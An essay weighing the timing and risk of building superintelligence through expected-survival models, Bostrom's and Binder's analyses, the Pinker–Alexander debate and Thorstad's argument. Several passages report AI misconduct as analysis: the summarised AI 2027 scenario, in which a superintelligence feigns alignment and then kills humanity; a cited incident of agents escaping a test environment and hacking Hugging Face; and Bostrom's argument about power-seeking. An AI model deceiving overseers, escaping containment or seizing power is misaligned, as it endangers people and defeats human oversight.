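Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is about why people make dangerous things. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Everyone installs it and earns $700. A farmer called Steve switches his filter off. His own waste costs him $1, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699, and they start to copy him. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, less than when everybody filtered. He still can't gain by switching his filter back on, because that would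 cost him $300 and save him $1.

Alexander calls this process Moloch, after the monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. A government could make the filters compulsory, but governments compete with each other too, and he sees the same process in arms races, among many other places. He thought people had kept some of what they valued partly because competition was not yet intense enough to take it away, and that better technology would intensify competition. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was too powerful to have competitors. It could look after the world as a gardener protects a slow-growing plant from weeds that would otherwise choke it.

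But people would have to build this gardener in the middle of such a contest. An AI company that skips safety work saves money and time, as Steve does, and pulls ahead of its rivals. Alexander's argument for wanting an aligned superintelligence is therefore an equally good reason to doubt that competing companies will produce one.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided existential risks by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. Until humanity can deflect large asteroids, for example, every century brings another chance of being hit by one. A step risk comes from making a particular transition and disappears once the transition is over. Making the transition faster doesn't reliably reduce the risk. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice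 as fast doesn't halve the danger.

Nuclear war is a state risk, which lasts as long as countries keep nuclear weapons. Launching the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and if the risk-reduction argument is right, a successful launch would also end most of the state risks. Bostrom imagined a lever that could speed up or slow down the world's development. Someone who worries mostly about state risks should speed development up if a safer era lies ahead, while someone who worries mostly about the step should slow it down if people would use the extra time to prepare. Human-made state risks could justify hurrying, but natural disasters hardly affect the choice. Humans have survived them for more than a hundred thousand years, so a few more decades of exposure add very little danger.

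This is why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if people face it without a superintelligence, launching a superintelligence has a 20% chance, and a successful superintelligence would make nanotechnology safe. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This comparison assumes that the launch is equally risky in either order. If people used the years in between to halve the risk of the launch to 10%, the chance of surviving with nanotechnology first would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, slightly better than with superintelligence first.

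By 2008 Yudkowsky was deciding which of two technologies should come first by asking whether each would help with the other. He still wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology, because nanotechnology's enormous computing power would help people build an AI but not align it. He also thought arguing about order was more practical than arguing about bans, because one group can speed up a technology by itself, whereas slowing one down takes most of the world and stopping one takes everybody. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives similar general advice, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

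This advice is hard to apply to AI because weaker AI comes before superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledged in 2026 that systems just short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons, enable huge numbers of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to cause a war. State risk may therefore rise just as humanity approaches the step to superintelligence, when people would most like to stop and prepare.

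### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose that all dangers other than superintelligence add up to a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them all. Without superintelligence, humanity's chance of surviving a century is about 82% (0.998^100). Building one now therefore gives better odds of surviving the century than never building one, as long as the one-off risk of extinction from the launch is below about 18%. Over 500 years, the chance of surviving without superintelligence falls to about 37%, so a launch would give better odds of survival if its risk were below about 63%.

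The figure of 0.2% is only illustrative, but it lies within the range that people have defended. Bostrom (2009) cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought the odds of surviving this century were no better than even. Spread evenly, these risks come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. Both figures include the risk from AI, which should be excluded here, and Leslie relied partly on a disputed argument about where we are likely to stand in the sequence of all humans. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from AI separately, and his estimates for the other risks add up to roughly 0.1% a year.

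If safety research is making progress, waiting to build can be better than either building now or never building. Suppose the one-off risk from launching is 20% today and falls by one percentage point a year. Launching now gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting a year gives about 80.8%, because there is a 99.8% chance of surviving the year and then an 81% chance of surviving the launch.

| Years waited | One-off risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of survival |
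|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 19% | 99.8% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

Waiting a year slightly reduces the one-off risk. It also exposes humanity to another year of background risk, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, since otherwise everyone would have died anyway. Waiting therefore reduces total risk as long as the yearly fall in the one-off risk is larger than the yearly background risk multiplied by the chance of a successful launch. In the first year of the example, the one-off risk falls by 1 percentage point, while the added background risk is 0.2% × 80%, or 0.16 points, so waiting is worthwhile. After 20 years the one-off risk is zero, and further waiting only adds background risk.

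Research is unlikely to bring the risk to zero on schedule. It seems more natural to suppose that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, so that progress slows as the easy problems run out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) works out this case. If *b* is the yearly background risk and *r* is the share of the one-off risk that research removes each year, the best time to launch is when the one-off risk has fallen to about *b* / (*b* + *r*). With a background risk of 0.1% and a yearly improvement of 10%, this threshold is about 1%. With the 0.2% background risk used here, it is about 2%, and if the one-off risk starts at 20%, the best wait is between 22 and 23 years.

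Binder drew two further conclusions. The first is that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because extinction is otherwise certain in the end. The second is that publishing a safety technique can make everyone less safe. A government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, and it may face more danger than humanity does. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would do best for itself by launching once the one-off risk from launching was down to about 9%. Suppose it has held off because that risk is 12%, and researchers then publish a technique that cuts it to 8%. The government launches straight away, when humanity would have been much better off waiting for 1% or 2%.

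People who think the one-off risk is already tiny have little reason to wait. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that fear of very improbable disasters shouldn't delay the benefits of AI. He granted that nobody had solved the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence, but thought people could reasonably expect to solve it. Even if he is right, the launch date matters, because a problem that takes twenty years to solve will still be unsolved in five. Most of the AI safety leaders polled in February 2026 also don't think the danger is tiny. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

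### Is the aim to save humanity or the people now alive?

Waiting seems to do little harm in these calculations because they count only a small yearly chance that humanity dies out. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and an aligned superintelligence might have cured many of them. Bostrom's 2026 paper centres on these deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replied that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Some opponents compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, where the sensible questions are whether to operate and how long to wait for a better surgeon.

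In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, would raise average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

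Bostrom then added the option of waiting. His formula is close to Binder's, but it measures the yearly harm of delay by the average person's chance of dying. That chance is about 2.5%, more than ten times the background risk of extinction used above. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, the two aims lead to very different answers about how long to wait.

| One-off risk if launched today | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive |
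|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 years | None |
| 20% | 22 to 23 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 31 years | 9 years |

People who agree about every fact can therefore still disagree by decades about when to launch. A parent who would accept a shorter life to make sure her grandchildren have children is closer to the middle column. A man with a year to live who thinks only of himself might want a launch even sooner than the right-hand column suggests.

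Several refinements in Bostrom's paper change the best launch dates but don't change the overall pattern much. People who value the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future should usually wait longer. Launching earlier is better if life afterwards would be much better than life now, and launching later is better if people dislike risking the years they already have. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The best delay is shorter if safety research goes very fast, because the work is soon finished, or very slowly, because it is hardly worth waiting for.

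Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause also matters, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a return to the earlier pace. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also modelled safety tests that can give wrong answers, and found that following a rule, such as launching soon if the system keeps passing, is better than picking a date. The rule helps only if the people in charge will hold back when the system fails. The plan also assumes that a system can be capable enough to study and still be safe to keep in a laboratory, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

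The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who counts Bostrom among his main influences, objected strongly in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thought it misdescribed the people it does include. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of everyone being killed in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. His main objection was that the paper doesn't mention consent. He wouldn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone takes the risk.

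In a LessWrong note introducing *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was already too long. A commenter expected people to repeat the surgery comparison and the slogan as general support for speeding up, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. The paper's answer was that the interests of people now alive are only one part of a sensible moral view, but worth working out separately. That is a fair defence of the paper, though it gives the slogan little support. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worth it for a small reduction in existential risk.

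Delaying superintelligence would also cause fewer deaths if medicine could advance without it. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without the dangerous general abilities. Bostrom's model supports part of his point. If people knew that other research would slow ageing by 90% within five years, a wait of 50 years might cause no more deaths than a wait of under ten years would today. But no treatment that does this exists yet.

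### Would a pause ever end?

All these calculations assume that AI development could resume after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy argues that it probably couldn't. wolajacy attributes the growth of AI to steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment, and says the investment depends on momentum. A pause would scare investors away and bring another AI "winter", a period when funding dries up. Restarting would be hard, and humanity might never build a superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate existential risk.

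Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, had rejected the same worry three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks a stopped AI industry is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. "Forever is a long time", she writes, and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the fear to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She suspects that people who feel it trust their own generation to make the decision, but not later ones.

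Grace has the stronger argument. AI research recovered from the winters that began in the 1970s and late 1980s. Chips would also keep improving during the kind of pause wolajacy describes, making a restart cheaper every year. But wolajacy gives a good reason to expect a pause to last longer than its supporters plan, perhaps by decades. Technologies sometimes stall for that long without anyone deciding to abandon them. For example, no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Bostrom describes how this could happen with superintelligence. If healthy, middle-aged people keep replacing decision-makers who grow old, whoever is in charge will always have a personal reason to wait a little longer.

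The more dangerous a launch would be today, the less a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. Suppose someone thinks that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If a launch now had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be worth it as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 46%. At a launch risk of 20%, the limit is about 15%. At 5%, it is just over 1%, and wolajacy's argument becomes hard to dismiss. The risk of permanence is not an objection for someone who would be content with a permanent ban.

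The danger of getting stuck also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its head start for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, though leads now last only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt its own military, and work might move abroad. An international ban with strict inspections could last as long as necessary, or much longer, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere. The inspectors' powers might also become a threat. If chips and methods kept improving during the ban, ending it could bring a sudden jump to systems that nobody had had time to adapt to.

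Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He cited the benefits of AI, the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states and his belief that AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, a pause long enough to make a launch safe would be the kind Bostrom thinks most likely to become permanent.

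## Is it plausible that intelligence could remove those dangers?

The calculations above assumed that a successful superintelligence would remove every other danger. For that to be true, intelligence has to be something a machine can have more of, and it has to be able to grow far past the human level. Engineers also have to be able to align the result, and a shortage of intelligence has to be what exposes people to wars and plagues.

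Critics have challenged lists of premises like this one for a decade. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski went through the premises of Bostrom's argument one at a time in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complained that believers begin with a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Someone who gives each of four independent premises an 80% chance should give all four together only 41%. But these four aren't independent, because evidence that machines can surpass human intelligence is also evidence that there is such a thing as intelligence to surpass. The last premise also doesn't have to be wholly true. A superintelligence that removed half of the other danger would still be worth something, and it is possible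 to calculate how much.

### One scale or many skills?

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *My Childhood Role Model* that, in lectures on the singularity, he liked to draw a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point. Their brains have the same parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. If the scale is accurate, a machine that has caught up with the village idiot is about to pass Einstein and has plenty of room to improve beyond him.

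Pinker thinks intelligence has no single scale. In an essay in the computer scientist Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy is intelligent if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will keep building "better and better gadgets" without ever reaching a superintelligence. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects the single scale in an interview with Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI doesn't think or reason as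 people do, and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does.

This position is awkward for Pinker because he defends IQ tests. People who know more words also tend to remember longer strings of digits, and psychologists call the common factor behind such correlations *g*, which might seem to extend beyond the human range. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker replies that *g* summarises differences among humans, as a consumer magazine's overall rating summarises differences among cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a supercar by extrapolating it. He adds that if a very high score on IQ tests were enough, superintelligence would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall digits far better than any person.

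Instead of defining superintelligence, Aaronson described a machine that almost anyone would call superintelligent: a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours. With thousands of similar simulations of John von Neumann and other geniuses, people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand the results. Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell's idea was to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to one, and thinking faster would just have led him to the same advice sooner.

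Aaronson's example shows that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and a physically possible one if brains work by computation. But Pinker's reply is a stronger objection to the risk-reduction argument than to the fear of AI. He told Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) that people will probably always have "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". A machine could kill a great many people if it were very good at only a few things, such as designing viruses and breaking into computers, but to remove every other danger it would have to be good at medicine, diplomacy, policing and much else.

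### The letters of autumn 2026

Pinker and Scott Alexander had taken opposite sides in that 2022 debate, and on 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), writing that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and that bets should be about checkable predictions. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. His main argument, repeated from 2022, was that a real intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow. He said believers instead treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing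 machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) responds to the mechanism argument that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He argues that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will pass human beings at some point. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just below the human level.

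He then went through Pinker's forecasts, which he traced back to 2019. GPT-3 had trouble with sums such as two trophies plus one, and Alexander expected larger models to get such problems right. Asked in 2022 whether each new model would avoid the blunders of the one before, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", arguing that the models had no picture of the world behind their words. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker told the Gazette that he had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and it had answered that there was no information about noon. Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

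AI did keep improving on at least one common measure. The research group METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Still, Alexander's account is a little unfair to Pinker. Pinker's sentence in the Gazette went on "but it will improve", and in 2022 he had admitted that large networks had already refuted his intuitions. He had also said in advance that fixing the blunders would not show that the models were approaching a general intelligence. He clearly lost the argument about engineering, but other evidence was needed to settle whether progress at many tasks adds up to a single growing ability.

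Alexander's evidence was that abilities rise together in other minds too. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats and across primate species, and he cited similar work that included birds. That last study, by MacLean and colleagues, compared 36 species on only two tests of self-control, which is a narrow basis for a general factor. His evidence about AI is better. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. Pinker's comparison with cars suggests one explanation, that AI companies improve everything at once, as carmakers do. But this doesn't support Pinker's conclusion, because if companies can keep doing that, it hardly matters whether the abilities come from one mechanism or many.

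Pinker's second piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November and opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe that alignment is solved. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was six weeks away. When the scenario was published, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the AI to arrive, but the killing in the story comes three years later. Pinker also attacked Alexander's estimates of the odds of human extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, reports that he called them "moods with decimal points".

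Robbins judged Pinker the winner over Alexander by two and a half points to one, but complained that the two men agreed about nearly everything practical. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. One disagreement is over AI's dependence on people. Pinker sees its need for human-produced chips and electricity as a safeguard against catastrophe, whereas Alexander expects humans to hand over control. On that point, *AI 2027* is less silly than Pinker makes it sound, because the machine in it gets its factories after years of being useful. If Pinker is right, though, the same dependence also limits how much an aligned superintelligence could protect people. If it can't act without human help, it can't disarm a nuclear power that refuses to cooperate.

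### What AI had done by the end of 2026

Alexander mentioned in his letter that an unreleased OpenAI model had just solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Greater results followed within weeks. On 23 November 2026, the day of Pinker's second piece, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can find the determinant of even a large table in a manageable number of additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent. Researchers had been trying to settle the question since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers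 are spread out, appeared the same month.

In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematical proofs among the results that would show, by 2030, how far scaling could go. He also gave a reason to expect plenty of room above the human level. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of the brain, and people were never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be odd if such a brain were close to the physical limit. The proofs of 2026 are what one would expect if he was right. The best mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for over 150 years, so it is fair to describe AI as above the human level in at least this field.

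Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. A proof is right or wrong whatever the state of the world, and a program called Lean can check it line by line. An AI can therefore try a huge number of approaches, discard the failures at once and learn from the successes. It never has to wait for an experiment, so Pinker's limit, the speed at which the world yields data, doesn't apply. No program can check whether a peace treaty will work. A government has to try one and finds out years later whether it worked, and by then it can't go back and try another.

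Driving is a better test of how ability turns into results. In 2022, Pinker thought AI was years if not decades from driving better than people, even though driving has a simple goal and only three kinds of movement to control. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers, at least in a mapped city, and he expected regulation and public unease to hold them back. Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Aaronson was closer on the timing, but the cars came out of a long effort aimed specifically at driving, as Pinker would have expected, and most cars still have a human driver.

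People who expect superintelligence usually hold three beliefs: AI will soon do most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at nearly every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of each belief from its speed and scale. The record of late 2026 is strong evidence for the direction, and the theorems are some evidence for the speed at which ability grows. They are much weaker evidence about how soon the world would change afterwards, which is the belief the risk-reduction argument depends on most.

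### Do wars and plagues come from too little intelligence?

Pinker wrote in 2022, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Designing a Covid-19 vaccine, for example, took a few days out of roughly eleven months, so a machine that designed it instantly would have shortened the wait by about 1%. Much of the rest went on a trial in which Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to fall ill, which greater intelligence could not have sped up. The final analysis rested on 196 cases.

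Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein he imagined speeding up already had Einstein's talent for going straight to the promising theories. The same reply partly works for vaccines. A better scientist learns more from each experiment and knows which ones to skip, and a superintelligence could have had vaccine candidates tested against whole families of viruses before an outbreak began. Pinker is right that the world limits the pace of discovery, but that limit is higher for a good experimenter than for a poor one, and nobody knows how much higher it would be for a superb one.

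Sometimes a danger persists even though people know how to remove it. Doctors have had a polio vaccine since 1955, and seventy years later wild polio was still paralysing children in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust kept vaccinators away. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the political writer Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Weather forecasting has such diminishing returns because small measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast after about two weeks, and a cleverer forecaster with the same measurements couldn't do much about it. Politics may well be even harder to forecast, because politicians react to the forecasts.

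The war in Ukraine is evidence for both sides. In early 2022 the American government predicted the Russian invasion publicly and in detail, and Russia invaded anyway, so foresight alone did not prevent the war. Yet Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory, and they might not have invaded if they had known how the next few years would go. A superintelligence could have told them, but they would have had to believe it, and they might not have trusted an American machine.

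Alexander's own example of the fish farmers is harder for him to answer than anything Pinker wrote. Steve switches off his filter even though he understands his situation perfectly, and so do his neighbours. Making all thousand of them geniuses would leave the lake just as dirty, because they need somebody who can make a rule and enforce it. The two sides in an arms race have the same problem when each would prefer that both disarmed but neither dares to go first. A superintelligence might help by inventing inspections that both sides trust, which is a problem intelligence can solve. Otherwise it would have to use force, and the danger would be removed by its power rather than its intelligence. For dangers of this kind, the premise that catastrophes come from too little intelligence is mostly false, and a superintelligence would reduce the risk only if it governed.

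### Tools, agents and Karnofsky's critique

A machine with that much power would need to be aligned. Pinker wrote in 2022 that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that somebody has to build it in from outside, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that an intelligent tool has no reason to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". This is a better reply to films about AI than to Bostrom, who never supposed that a machine would have such a desire. He argues that it would gather power because power is useful for almost any goal.

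In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, Page (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He concludes that misalignment is already a practical problem. Engineers may still be able to fix such faults, and they have had chances to learn from this incident. But they can't learn from any current system whether their methods would work on one too powerful to correct afterwards.

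In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested avoiding the problem. His critique of the Singularity Institute is now mainly of historical interest, but it was the most careful outside assessment the institute had received at the time. He thought that a machine built to maximise somebody's theory of the good would be extremely dangerous even if very able people had checked the theory, because any mistake in it would take effect at full strength. He also thought that the institute's argument required many specific things to be true at once, and that it overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps is a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very intelligent program could work in the same way, answering questions about how to cure a disease without setting out to cure it.

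Yudkowsky argued against the idea of tool AI in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). A mapping program is safe because people know what a good route looks like. A program asked for a plan to end a disease has to search through an enormous number of plans and rank them by some measure of success. If the measure leaves out something people care about, the plan may leave it out too. The user is unlikely to spot the fault in a plan of ten thousand steps, since anyone who could would have little need for the program.

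In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky said he had once seen the general worry about AI as a strange obsession but now saw it as a case of real early insight. Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, made the subject a priority and gave MIRI $500,000 that year. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

Events have partly supported both men's views. ChatGPT in 2022 was much more like Karnofsky's tool than anything the institute had described, since it answered a question and stopped. Companies then turned such models into agents because customers preferred having the work done for them to reading about how to do it.

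Karnofsky's idea still matters to the risk-reduction argument, because advice alone might remove a good part of the danger. In the earlier example, the background risk was 0.2% a year. Suppose that an agent would remove all of that risk but has a 20% chance of killing everyone at launch, while a tool would remove half of it and has a 2% chance. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is then 80% with the agent and about 89% with the tool. The tool remains the safer choice for about 200 years, after which its launch risk and the background risk it leaves in place add up to more than the agent's launch risk. During that time, people would also have the tool's good advice about how to build an agent.

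### If a superintelligence removed only half of the danger

In the same example, the case for launching is much weaker if a superintelligence removes only part of the background risk. When it removed all of that risk, the highest acceptable one-off risk over a century was about 18%. If it removes half, leaving 0.1% a year, a humanity that survives the launch has a chance of 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, of lasting the century, against 81.9% without a superintelligence. The launch is worth it only if (1 − *x*) × 90.5% is more than 81.9%, so the one-off risk *x* has to be below about 9.5%.

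| Share of the other risk removed | Highest acceptable one-off risk, over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 63% |
| Half | 9.5% | 39% |
| A tenth | 2% | 9.5% |

It is also worth waiting longer for a superintelligence that would remove less of the other risk. If it would remove only half, each year of delay does half as much harm, and the best wait for humanity's survival grows by six or seven years from the 22 to 23 given earlier. If it created new dangers, for instance by making weapons easier to design, and these outweighed the ones it removed, no one-off risk would be acceptable.

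### Thorstad's argument

Rationalists often say that preventing extinction matters more than nearly anything else because the future could be so long. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad showed that if the risk of extinction stays as high as many of them believe, the future is probably short, and preventing extinction is worth much less than they suppose.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity completes is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of completing the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of completing the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

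*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% a century, that comes to four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. What people gain by getting through it is this century plus whatever follows, which is worth

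*v* × [1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *v*/*r*.

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therworth half a century, and eliminating it is worth one. This holds whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel.

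One reply is that centuries may get better. If the second is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain becomes *f* × *v*/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, eliminating this century's risk would be worth five times as much as the first century. That is a larger gain, but still far less than the value of the millions of centuries people have in mind when they call the future astronomically valuable.

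Getting there requires risk to fall and stay low. If it drops to a lower level *s* in every later century, surviving this one is worth *v*/*s*, and the gain is *f* × *v* × *r*/*s*. With the example's background risk of 18% a century, the value of eliminating this century's risk depends almost entirely on what happens in later centuries.

| Risk in every later century | Value of abolishing this century's 18% risk |
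|---|---|
| 18%, as now | 1 century |
| 9.5%, if a superintelligence halves the yearly risk | 1.9 centuries |
| 1% | 18 centuries |
| 0.1% | About 180 centuries |

The risk also has to fall soon. At 18% a century, humanity has only about a 14% chance of lasting another thousand years, so a safe age that began after that would probably come too late.

Many rationalists accept this and say they expect a steep fall in risk, because a superintelligence would bring one. Others hope that people will settle other planets, or that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its weapons. The appeal to superintelligence is a valid reply to Thorstad, but it is only as strong as its premises. The machine would have to cut the danger by far more than half and keep it down for thousands of years, while staying aligned and holding off rivals that aren't. The examples of polio and the fish farmers suggest that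 intelligence alone wouldn't be enough.

A better reply is that nobody has to be sure that risk will fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 18% a century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1%. Abolishing this century's risk is then worth about 2.8 centuries on average, nearly three times Thorstad's figure, and most of that comes from the unlikely case. If risk would instead fall to one in a million per century in the unlikely case, the average rises above 1,800 centuries. The mathematics is correct, and a person who always follows expected value has to accept the result. But the case for putting preventing extinction ahead of everything else then rests on a possibility the person gives only a 1% chance, and plenty of people would refuse to make large sacrifices on that basis.

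Thorstad's result doesn't weaken the ordinary reasons for preventing extinction. More than eight billion people are alive, and lowering the chance that something kills them all by one percentage point saves 80 million of them on average, with no assumptions about the distant future. But the result shortens the time humanity should be willing to wait for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If risk stays at 18% a century, the same reduction is worth about as much as five and a half years of humanity living as it does now.

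## Should people who fear superintelligence build it first?

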